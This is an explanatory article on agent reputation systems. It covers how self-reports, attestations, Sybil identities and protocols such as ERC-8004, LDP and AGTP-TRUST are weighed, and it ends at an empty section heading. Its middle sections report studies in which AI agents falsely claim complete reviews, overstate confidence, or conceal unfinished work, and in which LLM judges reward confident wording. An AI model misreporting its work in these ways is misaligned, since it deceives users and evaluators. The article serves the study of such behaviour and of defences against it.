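# How Agent Reputation Systems Weigh Self-Reports Against Independent Evidence

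## Who says what in an agent reputation system

A reputation system collects statements about how a party has behaved and combines them to predict how it will behave next. Online marketplaces built such systems for human buyers and sellers. Developers are now building them for autonomous agents, which are programs that can plan a task, operate other software and spend money without a person approving each step. Many of these agents run on large language models. One company's agent may need to hire another company's agent that it has never dealt with. Singh (2026), in *What is ERC-8004?*, a guide to one public registry of agents, points out that familiar trust systems assume a platform in the middle, such as a company whose database holds the reviews or a card network that can reverse a payment. Agents that work across companies often share no such operator, but someone still has to decide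 which statements about an unfamiliar agent to believe.

Suppose a software firm wants an outside security audit of its payment code before release, and it leaves the hiring to a purchasing agent. The purchasing agent finds an audit agent it has never dealt with. The audit agent's public profile lists forty completed audits, all satisfactory.

The audit agent is the *subject*, and the purchasing agent is the *relying agent*, because it will rely on the subject's record. Each recorded statement about the subject's identity, abilities or past work is an *attestation*, and the party that makes it is the *attester*. The audit agent's *principal*, the person or organisation that controls it, is a small security company. The purchasing agent can learn little about that company from a name or a wallet address. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues for a fuller identity that links the operator,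 service address, model or software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour.

The principal matters because the audit agent and its most favorable reviewer may belong to the same company. If they do, the review is a *self-report*, which is any attestation whose attester is the subject or shares its principal. An *independent attestation* comes from a party that the subject's principal does not control and that does not gain from the subject's success. A former client normally qualifies, unless it collects a fee for every customer it refers.

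The security company can blur that line. It can open thirty accounts and use each one to praise the audit agent. These are *Sybil identities*, accounts that look like separate parties but belong to one principal. If the audit agent misses a flaw and a client loses money, the company can drop the damaged identity and register the same software under a new name, which is *whitewashing*. To guard against this, a purchasing agent might ignore every agent without a long independent record. That would shut out a better audit agent that launched yesterday. Nobody hires it because it has no clients to vouch for it, and it gets no clients because nobody hires it. This is the *cold start* problem.

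### Five steps from statement to decision

A statement about the audit agent goes through five steps before it affects the hiring decision. In the first step, someone makes the statement. The security company publishes the agent's profile, which lists forty satisfactory audits. Six clients report on audits they paid for; four were satisfied, and two say the agent missed flaws. Ten accounts with no other history each report a good audit.

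Next, the system assigns each attestation a *provenance grade*, a class or rank that reflects who made it and what evidence ties it to a real event. A review with a payment receipt would normally get a better grade than a bare rating from an unknown account. The system then turns the grade into an *evidence weight*, which is how much one attestation counts compared with a fully trusted observation. At a weight of 0.05, twenty reports count as much as one such observation.

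The fourth step combines the weighted statements. A simple rule is to divide the total weight of the good reports by the total weight of all reports. The weights below are invented for the example.

| Source | Audits reported | Reported as good | Weight per report | Weighted good | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit agent's own profile | 40 | 40 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Clients with payment receipts | 6 | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
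| Accounts with no history | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All | 56 | 54 | | 6.2 | 7.8 |

Without weights, 54 of the 56 reports are good, or 96%. With them the estimate falls to 6.2 divided by 7.8, about 79%.

Finally, the relying agent decides whether the estimate is high enough, given how serious a mistake would be. The software firm might require 90% for payment code and 75% for an internal tool in which a missed flaw would do little harm. The raw average meets both thresholds, while the weighted estimate meets only the lower one. The purchasing agent could also offer a small trial job first, or ask for a deposit, instead of accepting or refusing outright.

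### Why the source matters, and why self-reports stay in

A low weight on each self-report gives little protection when the subject can make as many as it likes. The security company earns money when a purchasing agent relies on its profile, and it can add claims to that profile for free. If the profile claimed four hundred audits instead of forty, at the same weight of 0.05 per report, the formula would give 94%, and the audit agent would meet the threshold for payment code even though the client reports had not changed.

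Self-reports can also be false without any intent to deceive. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, which compares how agent protocols establish trust, Hu and Rong (2025) warn that agents running on language models may hallucinate skills they lack or describe themselves inconsistently under pressure from a prompt. A digital signature shows who sent the profile and that nobody altered it in transit, but the contents may still be wrong.

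Independent reports can also be inaccurate. A rival audit company gains from the subject's failure rather than its success, and Hu and Rong count the defamation of competitors among the standard attacks on reputation systems. Honest clients have trouble judging quality, and the problem is severe in auditing because an audit that finds nothing looks the same whether the code was clean or the auditor was careless. The client may learn which it was months later, or never. A good rating written on the day of delivery, though sincere and independent, may therefore carry little information about how many flaws the audit missed.

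Self-reports are still useful because they are sometimes the only evidence available. If the audit agent worked overnight on its own servers, its log may be the only account of which files it opened and which of its tools failed. Hu and Rong make a similar point about facts that change too fast for outsiders to certify, such as whether an agent currently has spare capacity.

Others can also use a self-report to decide where to look. A purchasing agent can shortlist an agent that says "This agent audits payment code", and a second auditor can test the claim that "the function on line 212 rounds in the wrong direction" in minutes. Hu and Rong recommend using an agent's claims this way, to select candidates for further vetting by credentials, proofs, reputation or small trials.

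Some self-reports are admissions of fault. If the audit agent reports that its analysis crashed on two files, it risks its fee and its standing, so it has little reason to make that up. A system that gave every self-report the same low weight would waste this information. Admissions still call for some caution, because a principal planning a large deception could confess to small faults to make the rest of its account more believable.

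### Six bases of trust

The purchasing agent can use more than statements to make its decision. Hu and Rong sort the mechanisms in agent protocols into six models, whose names recur in the literature on agents. The table applies each model to the audit and shows where the subject's statements about itself play a part.

| Model | What the purchasing agent relies on | Role of the subject's word |
|---|---|---|
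| Brief | A verifiable credential, such as a security certification | None if an outside body issued it; full if the subject did |
| Claim | The audit agent's description of itself | Full |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence that a certain program ran | None for the fact proved, though the subject may choose which facts to prove |
| Stake | A deposit that the audit agent loses if it breaks the rules | None; the deposit makes a false promise expensive |
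| Reputation | Feedback from earlier clients | None, unless the "clients" are Sybil identities |
| Constraint | Limits on what the audit agent can do, such as read-only access to the code | None |

Claim is the only one of the six that always depends on what the subject says about itself. Brief is the easiest to misread because Hu and Rong discuss it mainly as a matter of trusted authorities but define it to include credentials that an agent issues to itself. Such a credential can pass every cryptographic check and still be a self-report, so the purchasing agent has to verify who issued it as well as whether the signature is valid.

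Proof and Stake solve the problem for some tasks, but only partly for an audit. Hardware evidence could show that a particular analysis program ran on a particular version of the payment code, but not that the program found every serious flaw, because nobody can write down in advance what a complete list would contain. Hu and Rong acknowledge that nobody can prove an agent did a task correctly unless the task can be specified and checked. They also describe partial logging, in which an agent proves only the actions that make it look good. A deposit also depends on checking the work, because somebody must establish fault before the audit agent can lose its money.

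Constraint works differently from the other five. Read-only access stops the audit agent from planting a back door in the payment code even if it is dishonest, so the purchasing agent doesn't need to judge its character. But read-only access doesn't improve the quality of the audit.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single model is enough and that the mix should depend on the stakes. They consider claims and credentials sufficient for finding candidates and for harmless requests. For moderate stakes, they recommend signed instructions, small refundable deposits and a minimum reputation. For consequential actions, they want proofs or checks by several validators, with reputation helping to rank the eligible agents but never replacing the proofs. They based these judgments on an analysis of protocol designs and didn't measure how often agents cheat under each, so the tiers are best read as engineering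 advice. The advice is also hard to apply to the audit case, because the stakes are high but the quality of an audit largely can't be proved. Hu and Rong themselves say reputation is useful where formal verification is impractical, so the purchasing agent will have to weigh other parties' reports.

Current protocols leave users to do much of the work of weighing self-reports against independent evidence. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), a common format in which agents describe themselves and exchange messages, has each agent publish an "agent card" with its identity and skills. In Hu and Rong's terms, A2A relies mostly on Claim and Constraint, and it doesn't specify a shared reputation system. This can work inside a company that already knows every participant and can block everyone else, but in an open market the agent card is just another self-report.

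### ERC-8004

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for a public agent registry on Ethereum, a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). Researchers have used it for their largest measurements of agent feedback. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis proposed it in *ERC-8004* in August 2025 as a trust layer on top of A2A, and it went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026. The standard defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a unique token that points to a file with its name, description and service addresses. The reputation registry stores feedback as a number with up to two descriptive tags and an optional link to a longer file, which may include proof of payment. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work, such as one by a validator that repeats the job and forfeits a deposit if it reports dishonestly. In *Can Trustless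 Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registered agents and over 150,000 feedback records on Ethereum and two other blockchains by mid-May 2026, and found the feedback a poor guide to trust.

ERC-8004 mainly standardises the first of the five steps. The registration file is a self-report. According to a later draft of the specification on Ethereum's site, cryptography can tie the file to the agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised capabilities work or are harmless. The reputation registry offers summary functions but, as Singh explains, deliberately computes no official score, so each user can weigh the same records differently.

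The rules on who may leave feedback have loosened. In the first draft, the hired agent had to authorise a client before that client could leave feedback, which gave the agent some control over who rated it. In the deployed version, any address can rate an agent except those of its owner and operators, which rules out the most direct kind of self-report. But the exception applies to addresses, and a principal can hold many, so the security company could still rate its audit agent from a new address that neither owns nor operates it. An agent's record can also pass to a different principal, because the identity token is transferable. Singh warns that a buyer can acquire an old identity together with its good history.

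The validation registry was supposed to supply the stronger evidence, although the agent's side influences this too, because its owner or operator opens the request and names the validator. So far the registry has supplied no evidence on the main networks. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), dated 26 April, lists it on test networks only, pending work on hardware attestation, and Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed main-network deployment up to 13 May. On 9 September, Singh reported that the developers had withdrawn the registry for rework and left it out of the official main-network set. Teams that want validation in the meantime have to arrange it with individual providers.

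## What happens when self-reports are believed

With ERC-8004's validation registry withdrawn, a purchasing agent finds many registered profiles but few independent checks of them. Its simplest option is to hire the agent that advertises the highest quality. Suppose it is choosing among three audit agents, and quality means the share of serious flaws an agent finds.

| Agent | True quality | Claimed quality |
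|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.95 |

A router, the program that assigns tasks, will send every audit to C if it picks the agent with the highest claim, and it will get a quality of 0.5. Ignoring the claims and choosing at random would average 0.7, even though two of the three claims are exactly true.

The harm depends on who exaggerates and by how much. If C claimed 0.85, A would still come first, so C's lie would make no difference. If B claimed 0.95 and C told the truth, the router would get 0.7, no worse than random choice. If all three agents exaggerated by the same amount, their order would stay the same. Choosing by claims does worse than chance only when the agent with the highest claim is worse than the pool's average. That becomes likely when weak agents exaggerate more than strong ones, and they have more reason to, because C, unlike A, can't win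 work on its real score.

### The Provenance Paradox experiments

Prakash (2026) named this failure and tried to measure it in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*. The paper extends the LLM Delegate Protocol, Prakash's own format for passing tasks between agents, in which each agent publishes quality scores.

The main experiment was a simulation without any language models. Each of ten agents had a fixed true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven claimed a score within 0.02 of the truth. The other three overstated their quality by 0.35 to 0.45, which put their claims above every honest one. Prakash ran 100 tasks under each of three rules for choosing an agent: at random, by highest self-claimed score, or by highest "attested" score. The quality of each output was the chosen agent's true quality plus a small random error. The last column below comes from a separate test with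 real models.

| Routing rule | Simulated quality (mean ± standard deviation) | Tasks sent to an exaggerating agent in the simulation | Real-model score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.68 ± 0.17 | 25% | 9.30 |
| Highest self-claim | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 100% | 8.90 |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 ± 0.04 | 0% | 9.30 |

The simulated means moved by no more than 0.01 when Prakash repeated the run with ten random seeds, so chance doesn't explain the gap. But the set-up nearly guaranteed the gap, because the exaggerating agents were weak and their claims always ranked highest. One headline figure also looks wrong. Prakash reports that attested routing beat random routing by 9.51 standard deviations, but the published means and spreads give about 2.2. The same calculation for attested against self-claimed routing gives about 10, so the 9.51 may belong to that comparison.

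Prakash then varied the share of exaggerating agents from 10% to 70%, the size of the exaggeration from about 0.1 to 0.5, and the number of agents from 5 to 20. Self-claimed routing did worse than random choice in 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by 0.25 or more. These results fit Prakash's description of the effect as "real but not universal" better than the abstract's claim that it emerges reliably whenever dishonest agents are present.

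The real-model test used three versions of Anthropic's Claude: Sonnet, the smaller Haiku, and a copy of Haiku told to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy's self-reported score was 0.95, while the other two reported 0.85 and 0.80. Each rule handled ten reasoning tasks, and Sonnet graded the answers. Self-claimed routing always picked the restricted copy and scored 0.4 points below random choice. Prakash gives no error bars. A gap of 0.4 over ten tasks is four points in total, which one badly graded answer could produce, and Sonnet sometimes graded its own work. Always using Sonnet only tied with random choice, which is odd because a random mix that includes the restricted copy should do worse than the best model. Ten tasks were probably too few, or too easy, to tell the models apart.

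Prakash acknowledges that a single quality number doesn't capture how a real model's quality varies across prompts, types of task and time, and that the routing result needs a larger test on real models.

### Are attested scores immune?

The protocol labels each score by who vouches for it, and Prakash argues that a router is "immune to the provenance paradox" if it accepts only scores from a trusted issuer or an external benchmark. The experiments didn't test this, because the simulation used the agent's true quality as its attested score, which assumes a perfect issuer. Prakash concedes that the protocol has no working attestation system yet, and that trust in an attested score depends on the issuer's credibility, the age of the score and whether it covers the task.

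If C's company pays a dishonest issuer to certify a score of 0.95, the router again picks C and gets 0.5. The same failure can occur without anyone lying if the benchmark tests the wrong skill. Its developers may have tuned C to find the short textbook bugs in a public test set, where it does score 0.95, while it still finds only half the flaws in payment code. A rule that counts only attested scores also makes a high attested score more valuable, so C's company has more reason to look for a lenient issuer.

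Honest random errors are less dangerous, but choosing the top score magnifies them. Suppose an issuer tests ten agents that all have a true quality of 0.7, and its scores have a standard error of 0.1. The highest of the ten scores will average about 0.85. The router does no worse than random choice here because the agents are equally good, but a firm that requires a quality of 0.75 would accept an agent below its standard. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described the same effect in auctions, where the winner's estimate of the prize's value tends to be too high.

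An issuer can also end up relying on the agent's own word without meaning to. Evaluators often ask a language model to read the record of a job and judge whether it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested five such judges on customer-service tasks where a database showed the real outcome. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 AUROC at telling false claims of success from true ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges gave more credit to runs that closed with confident wording, whether or not the work had been done. An issuer that graded with these judges would produce scores that appear independent but partly reflect how confident the agent sounded.

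Those judges are models from 2024 and 2025, and a newer model does better when it checks each claim against the log. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, built such a checker with GPT-6 Astra. It caught 87% of the claims that human annotators had marked as false or unsupported, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. The same model caught only 60% when it was just given the log and asked to find unfaithful claims.

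### What costless messages can convey

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models how much a receiver can learn from a sender who gains by exaggerating. The sender knows something the receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. Messages are free and the receiver can't check them, a situation economists call cheap talk. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

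Suppose an audit agent's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The client wants to give it a job whose size matches its quality, but the agent wants a job 0.1 larger. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from the size it prefers. Exact reports can't stay reliable because an agent of quality 0.6 would say 0.7 if the client believes its reports. The client would learn to subtract 0.1, and the agent would then say 0.8.

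The agent can still credibly send two coarse messages, "low" for quality below 0.3 and "high" for quality above it. The client answers each with the average of its range, so "low" earns a job of size 0.15 and "high" a job of size 0.65. An agent of quality exactly 0.3 wants a job of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it is indifferent between the messages. Agents of lower quality prefer "low" and agents of higher quality prefer "high", which makes both messages believable. In general, if the agent wants a job larger than its quality by *b*, the boundary is at 0.5 − 2*b*. The boundary reaches zero at *b* = 0.25, and for any *b* of that size or larger the messages carry no information.

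An audit agent that earns the same fee whatever it finds is in an even worse position, because it wants the job regardless of its quality and will send whichever message gets it hired. A client who understands this ignores the message and is back to choosing at random, which gives an average of 0.7 in the three-agent example. The result of 0.5 requires a router that takes the numbers literally, which a receiver in this theory never does.

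This pessimistic result depends on the conflict of interest. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that free messages can reveal everything when sender and receiver want the same outcome, but nothing useful when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two agents that belong to one company and share its losses are close to the first case, so one can reasonably believe the other when it says it can't do a job. The theory also assumes that the receiver knows what the sender wants, and a client who misjudges this may believe too much or too little.

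Repeated dealings might restore honesty, since an agent that exaggerates today could lose work tomorrow. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies this in a two-round model. For each task, an agent knows whether its chance of success is high or low and reports one or the other. The user then delegates the task for a fee or does it herself, and she sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates. If a finished job is worth 10 to her, doing it herself costs 4, and the fee is 1, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is above 70%.

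Arghal and colleagues proved that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame bad luck when the agent failed after a confident report, so the agent could safely exaggerate its confidence. An agent may also understate its confidence when it expects to fail, so that she keeps the task and never sees it fail.

A language model then played the agent and was told its true chance of success. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. By the paper's calculation, this behaviour destroys 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss (71%) comes from information that the reports no longer carry, which the user can't recover by any strategy. The game has two rounds and two levels of confidence, and the agent collects its fee even when it fails, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to markets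 that pay by results.

### When silence counts against an agent

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and claims that the sender can withhold but can't falsify at the other. Grossman and Milgrom began to study the second kind in separate articles in 1981. In Milgrom's article, a salesman on commission knows several facts about a product and may reveal or conceal each one. If revealing them costs nothing and the buyer can tell when he is holding something back, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

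Suppose agents A, B and C have qualities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Each holds a test result that shows its true quality, and nobody can forge one, so none can lie about it. If all three stay silent, a client expects the average, 0.7, from each. A therefore gains by showing its result. The client now expects 0.6 from a silent agent, the average of B and C, so B gains by showing its result too. Only C remains, so the client can infer that its quality is 0.5, and C gains nothing by staying silent.

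This chain breaks easily. If showing a result is as bad for an agent as a 0.12 drop in the client's estimate of its quality, A still shows its result, but B stays silent because it would net 0.58 by showing its result and gets 0.6 by not showing it. The client then can't tell B from C.

It also fails when an agent may have an innocent reason for staying silent. Suppose each agent has only a 50% chance of having a test result. Some silent agents are then untested, and the client's best estimate for a silent agent is 0.65. C can hide a bad result and look better than it is. If A is untested, as new agents are, it looks much worse than it is.

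The buyer's ability to notice withheld facts is the hardest condition to meet with software. An agent's developers can run a benchmark twenty times and publish only the best result. The published number is true, and a buyer who doesn't know about the other nineteen runs has no reason to be suspicious. The buyer must also be sceptical when information is missing. A router that replaces a missing score with the market average rewards every agent with a below-average score for withholding it.

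### How accurately agents report their own work

Both theories assume that the agent knows its own quality, but language-model agents often don't. Penalizing wrong claims can remove an agent's motive to lie, but it may still be mistaken. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them, and every model was overconfident. They also offered each model nine successive contracts that paid $1 for success and deducted $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that the model could do about half of them. Even when it could see its earlier failures, every model kept predicting success more than half the time. Some, including several Claude Sonnet models, learned to turn down more work and earned more as a result.

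*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, each a change to a real software project. After a coding agent wrote its patch, a second agent running on the same model inspected the patch and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
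| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

A router that chose the most confident model would pick Gemini 3 Pro and succeed 22% of the time, while random choice would average 28%. As in the three-agent example, believing self-reports leads to a worse choice, but here no agent is lying. With only 100 tasks, each success rate is uncertain by plus or minus eight or nine points, so a larger test might change the order. Within a single model, the confidence estimates also barely distinguished good patches from bad ones, with AUROC values between 0.51 and 0.58. Consulting several models wouldn't have helped much, because all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks when asked before the work began, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

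Agents should find it easier to report accurately on finished work than to forecast, because they have a record of what they did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested such reports on five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service. They ran twelve recent models a total of 1,140 times and checked the logs to see which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared there. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file wholly unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, either because it falsely claimed a full review (52.8%) or because it didn't mention the gap (27.5%). The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the jobs demanding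 because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates are probably lower for routine work.

Reports from ordinary use are better, though still unreliable. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports, each from a different session between a developer and a coding agent, and compared them with the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Much of the work behind such claims was real. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfinished. The developers had all chosen to publish their logs, and Yang and colleagues don't present the figure as an estimate for coding agents in general.

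Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can check. In Advani's customer-service data, the agent claimed success in 45% of failed airline jobs and 47% of failed retail jobs, but in only 3% of failed telecom jobs, where a simulated customer could see the state of the device. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, and Advani wants more settings like this before attributing the lower rate to the customer's ability to see the device.

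Agents' admissions of failure were much more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of coding agents that build and improve other agents, compared final reports with the logs. The logs contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. With so few cases, the true rate of false admissions could be as high as 13%. In the file-review tests, agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 77% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, compared with 58% for agents that falsely claimed a complete one. A reputation system that counted only missed defects would therefore rank the candid agents last, even though their users knew the review was unfinished.

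## Grading a statement by its source

A reputation system has to store more than a score if it is to treat an agent's admission of failure differently from its claim of success. A purchasing agent that finds "quality 0.9" in an audit agent's record can't tell how much to trust the number without knowing where it came from. A provenance grade summarizes the number's origin and depends mostly on the answers to five questions.

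- Who made the statement? The security company wrote the audit agent's profile, and clients wrote the reviews. The answer separates self-reports from independent attestations, as long as the relying agent can tell which accounts share a principal.
- Who chose to show it? A client may have written an honest review that the purchasing agent sees only because the audit agent put it forward and kept others back.
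- What event does it come from? A review of one paid audit, on one version of the code, describes a job that somebody can look up. A rating that names no job might not describe any.
- How thorough was the check? "No flaws missed" means little from a client who skimmed the audit on the day it arrived, and much more from a second auditor who spent a week attacking the same code.
- How old is it? If the security company replaced the model behind its agent last week, last year's reviews describe different software under the same name.

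Three recent designs for grading agents each cover some of these questions. The LLM Delegate Protocol (LDP), which Prakash used for the routing experiments, labels each quality score with one of four claim types. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes an evidence record with a field for the strength of the check. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), usually shortened to AGTP-TRUST, sorts agents into three trust tiers for the Agent Transfer Protocol, a proposed system for identifying agents and carrying their requests.

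| | LDP claim types | AgentReputation evidence record | AGTP-TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the statement? | Main basis of the label | No field for the verifier | An issuer signs the trust score |
| Who chose to show it? | No field | No field, though the design prevents later deletion | No field |
| What event does it come from? | Recent calls, for one of the four types | A named task | Registration, for the tier |
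| How thorough was the check? | No field for scores; a separate label for finished work | Ordinal "strength" | Proof of identity only, for the tier |
| How old is it? | Date needed for third-party scores | Timestamp | Timestamp on the score |
| Proposal or running? | Published code, but no working attestation service | Proposal, neither built nor tested | Early draft; Hood reports some shipped implementations |

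### The four claim types of LDP

A *self-claimed* score comes from the agent itself, with no outside check. A *runtime-observed* score comes from the LDP software, which measures how the agent performed over its recent calls and gives the newest the most weight. An *issuer-attested* score is backed by a trusted third party, such as a company's evaluation service, which must give its identity and a date. An *externally benchmarked* score comes from an outside service that has run the agent through a standard set of tasks.

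Prakash wants a self-claimed score of 0.95 for reasoning to carry less weight than an externally benchmarked 0.85 for the same skill. Each skill has its own source label, so an agent may have a benchmarked score for writing code but only a self-claimed one for creative writing.

The runtime-observed label doesn't specify who runs the software. If the purchasing agent's company runs it, the score summarises that company's own experience. If the security company runs it, the score is a self-report despite the label. Prakash's definition also doesn't explain how the software would judge quality, which for an audit requires more than timing answers and counting crashes.

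Runtime observation may be the most relevant evidence a firm has, because it can cover the firm's own jobs. Prakash's strict router would discard it, since the router accepts only statements labeled issuer-attested or externally benchmarked.

LDP has a second scale for finished work, with the values unverified, self-verified, peer-verified, tool-verified and human-verified. It records what kind of party checked a result but not how thoroughly. An audit would get the label "human-verified" whether a person glanced at it or repeated it.

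Prakash added these labels after the first paper on the protocol, *LDP* (2026), found that noisy confidence scores made combined answers worse than having no scores. *LDP* left open whether agents should declare their own identity fields or have outsiders certify them. The format couldn't distinguish the two at that stage, since Prakash's *LDP Protocol Specification (RFC)* (2026), dated 9 March, gives each capability only a "quality hint" between 0 and 1, with no field for its source.

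The follow-up paper adds the claim types as optional fields, and Prakash has published Python and Rust code that supports them. Older software can skip these fields, so an older router would receive the same 0.95 with no indication that the agent had written it. A newer router isn't much safer yet, because the agent publishes its own identity card, including the label. An agent can mark its own score "issuer-attested" until issuers sign their scores, and Prakash lists signatures on claims as future work.

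### AgentReputation's evidence record

In Chishti and colleagues' framework, a client who posts a software job also specifies a "verification regime", which sets out the properties to examine, the method and the conditions for success. Each completed check produces a record with seven fields: agent, task, regime, outcome, strength, timestamp and integrity. The integrity field records later events, such as a dispute, a reversed verdict or a financial penalty.

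Strength is a rank that reflects how informative a check is and how hard it would be for an agent to game. In the example from Chishti and colleagues, static analysis, which inspects code without running it, ranks below automated tests, which rank below an expert who actively tries to break the work. With these records, a client can find out how many security audits an agent has passed under expert review, which the client couldn't learn from an average star rating.

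The record has no field for the person or program that did the checking, even when the regime requires an expert. This looks like an oversight, because Chishti and colleagues also warn that verifiers may collude with agents and that honest experts disagree. They want the system to account for each verifier's reliability over time, which it can't do unless it stores the verifier's name.

The framework files the records on separate "reputation cards", one for each type of task. Chishti and colleagues illustrate why with the case of a client who needs a security audit of a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, that handles $10 million. Agent alpha has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate under automated tests, plus 10 security tasks that automated scanners checked. Agent beta, which is newer, has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits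 with an 85% success rate, and experts reviewed those audits by hand.

Chishti and colleagues give no success rate for alpha's ten security tasks. If alpha passed all ten, the comparison depends on which records the client counts.

| Records counted | Alpha | Beta | Higher success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 92% of 510 | 87% of 80 | Alpha |
| Security tasks only | 100% of 10 | 85% of 30 | Alpha |
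| Security tasks that experts checked | None | 85% of 30 | Beta |

Filtering by task type removes alpha's 500 debugging jobs, but alpha is still ahead because of ten scanner results. Those results are weak evidence because a scanner recognises only known patterns. Alpha could have passed by running a similar scanner and copying its output, which wouldn't help it find a flaw that no scanner recognises.

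Filtering by strength alone would favour beta here only because experts did not review alpha's debugging work. If they had, alpha would have come out ahead with 500 expert-checked successes and failures, none of them about security. The client therefore needs to filter by task type as well as strength.

Beta's lead is only moderate. With 30 audits, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from roughly 68% to 94%, which is wide for a contract that secures $10 million. The 85% figure is illustrative, since no whole number of successes in 30 audits gives it. Chishti and colleagues would let the client hire beta with a standard deposit, and either reject alpha or require a much larger deposit.

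Using separate cards also goes further than necessary by excluding debugging experience completely. An agent that is good at tracing why a program fails is probably better than average at finding security flaws, though the two skills should not be treated as equal. Experiments would be needed to measure how well one predicts the other, and *AgentReputation* includes none. Each additional category also leaves fewer records on every card, so in a system with fine categories, a capable agent will often have an empty card for the job at hand.

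### The tiers of AGTP-TRUST

AGTP-TRUST's tiers rank the proof of an agent's identity at registration, so they don't show how well the agent works.

A Tier 1 agent has proved control of an internet domain, has its registration recorded in a public log, or has proved control of both a domain and a blockchain address. A Tier 2 agent names an organisation without proving the connection. It must carry a warning, and without a further certificate it may do little more than query documents and knowledge bases. Tier 3 is for development and testing.

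A separate trust score between 0 and 1 measures behaviour. An issuer computes the score by its own formula and signs it. Hood compares issuers to credit bureaus, which may score the same person differently. The specification forbids conflating the tier with the score. Its example is a Tier 1 agent with a poor record and a score of 0.30 beside a Tier 2 agent with a good record and a score of 0.85. If both offered security audits, the purchasing agent would know more about who is accountable for the Tier 1 agent but have more reason to expect good work from the Tier 2 agent.

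The separation is incomplete, though, because the suggested components of the trust score include the strength of the agent's identity proof, alongside its behavioural history, rule compliance, reputation among peers and evidence about the environment in which it runs. A Tier 1 agent can therefore get credit for its domain name twice, in its tier and in a score that is supposed to describe behaviour. A purchasing agent can correct for this if the issuer publishes the components, which the draft recommends but doesn't require.

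Hood pays more attention to age than the other two designs do. The draft recommends setting a trust score's maximum age according to what the relying agent is about to authorise.

| Action | Recommended maximum age of score |
|---|---|
| Read-only query | 24 hours |
| Task with no outside effect | 1 hour |
| Task that changes an outside system | 5 minutes |
| Delegation with elevated authority | 1 minute |
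| Purchase or other financial transaction | 30 seconds |

These limits conflict with the advice to issuers, who may refresh the scores of transacting agents as seldom as every five minutes. An issuer that did so would have a score fresh enough for a purchase only 10% of the time. The timestamp also records when the issuer calculated the score, so a ten-second-old score can rest entirely on audits from last year. The limits protect against an agent that presents an outdated score after its issuer has marked it down, but to detect stale evidence the relying agent would need the dates of the jobs.

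The rules on self-reports have become stricter. In Hood's June 2026 version, issuers were to prefer observable evidence over what agents attest about themselves as the basis for a score's components. The 30 October version recommends giving self-attested properties no weight, which would also discard an agent's admissions of fault.

Another rule in the same draft, however, requires the server that publishes an agent's identity document to show any tier the operator has declared in it, even when the registration record gives a different one. An operator could thus declare Tier 1 for an agent that registered at Tier 2. The draft allows relying agents to act on the tier in a response header without consulting the identity document, so they might be trusting a self-report. To rule that out, a relying agent would have to follow the proof of identity back to its source, as Hood requires of coordinators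 that admit agents to networks reserved for Tier 1.

AGTP-TRUST is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but it is not itself a standard. Hood calls it an early working draft and leaves open how issuers should calculate behavioural history. According to its change log, unnamed developers have already shipped the tier-loading rule and the response headers, so the identity tiers are closer to use than the behavioural scores.

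### References that the subject selects

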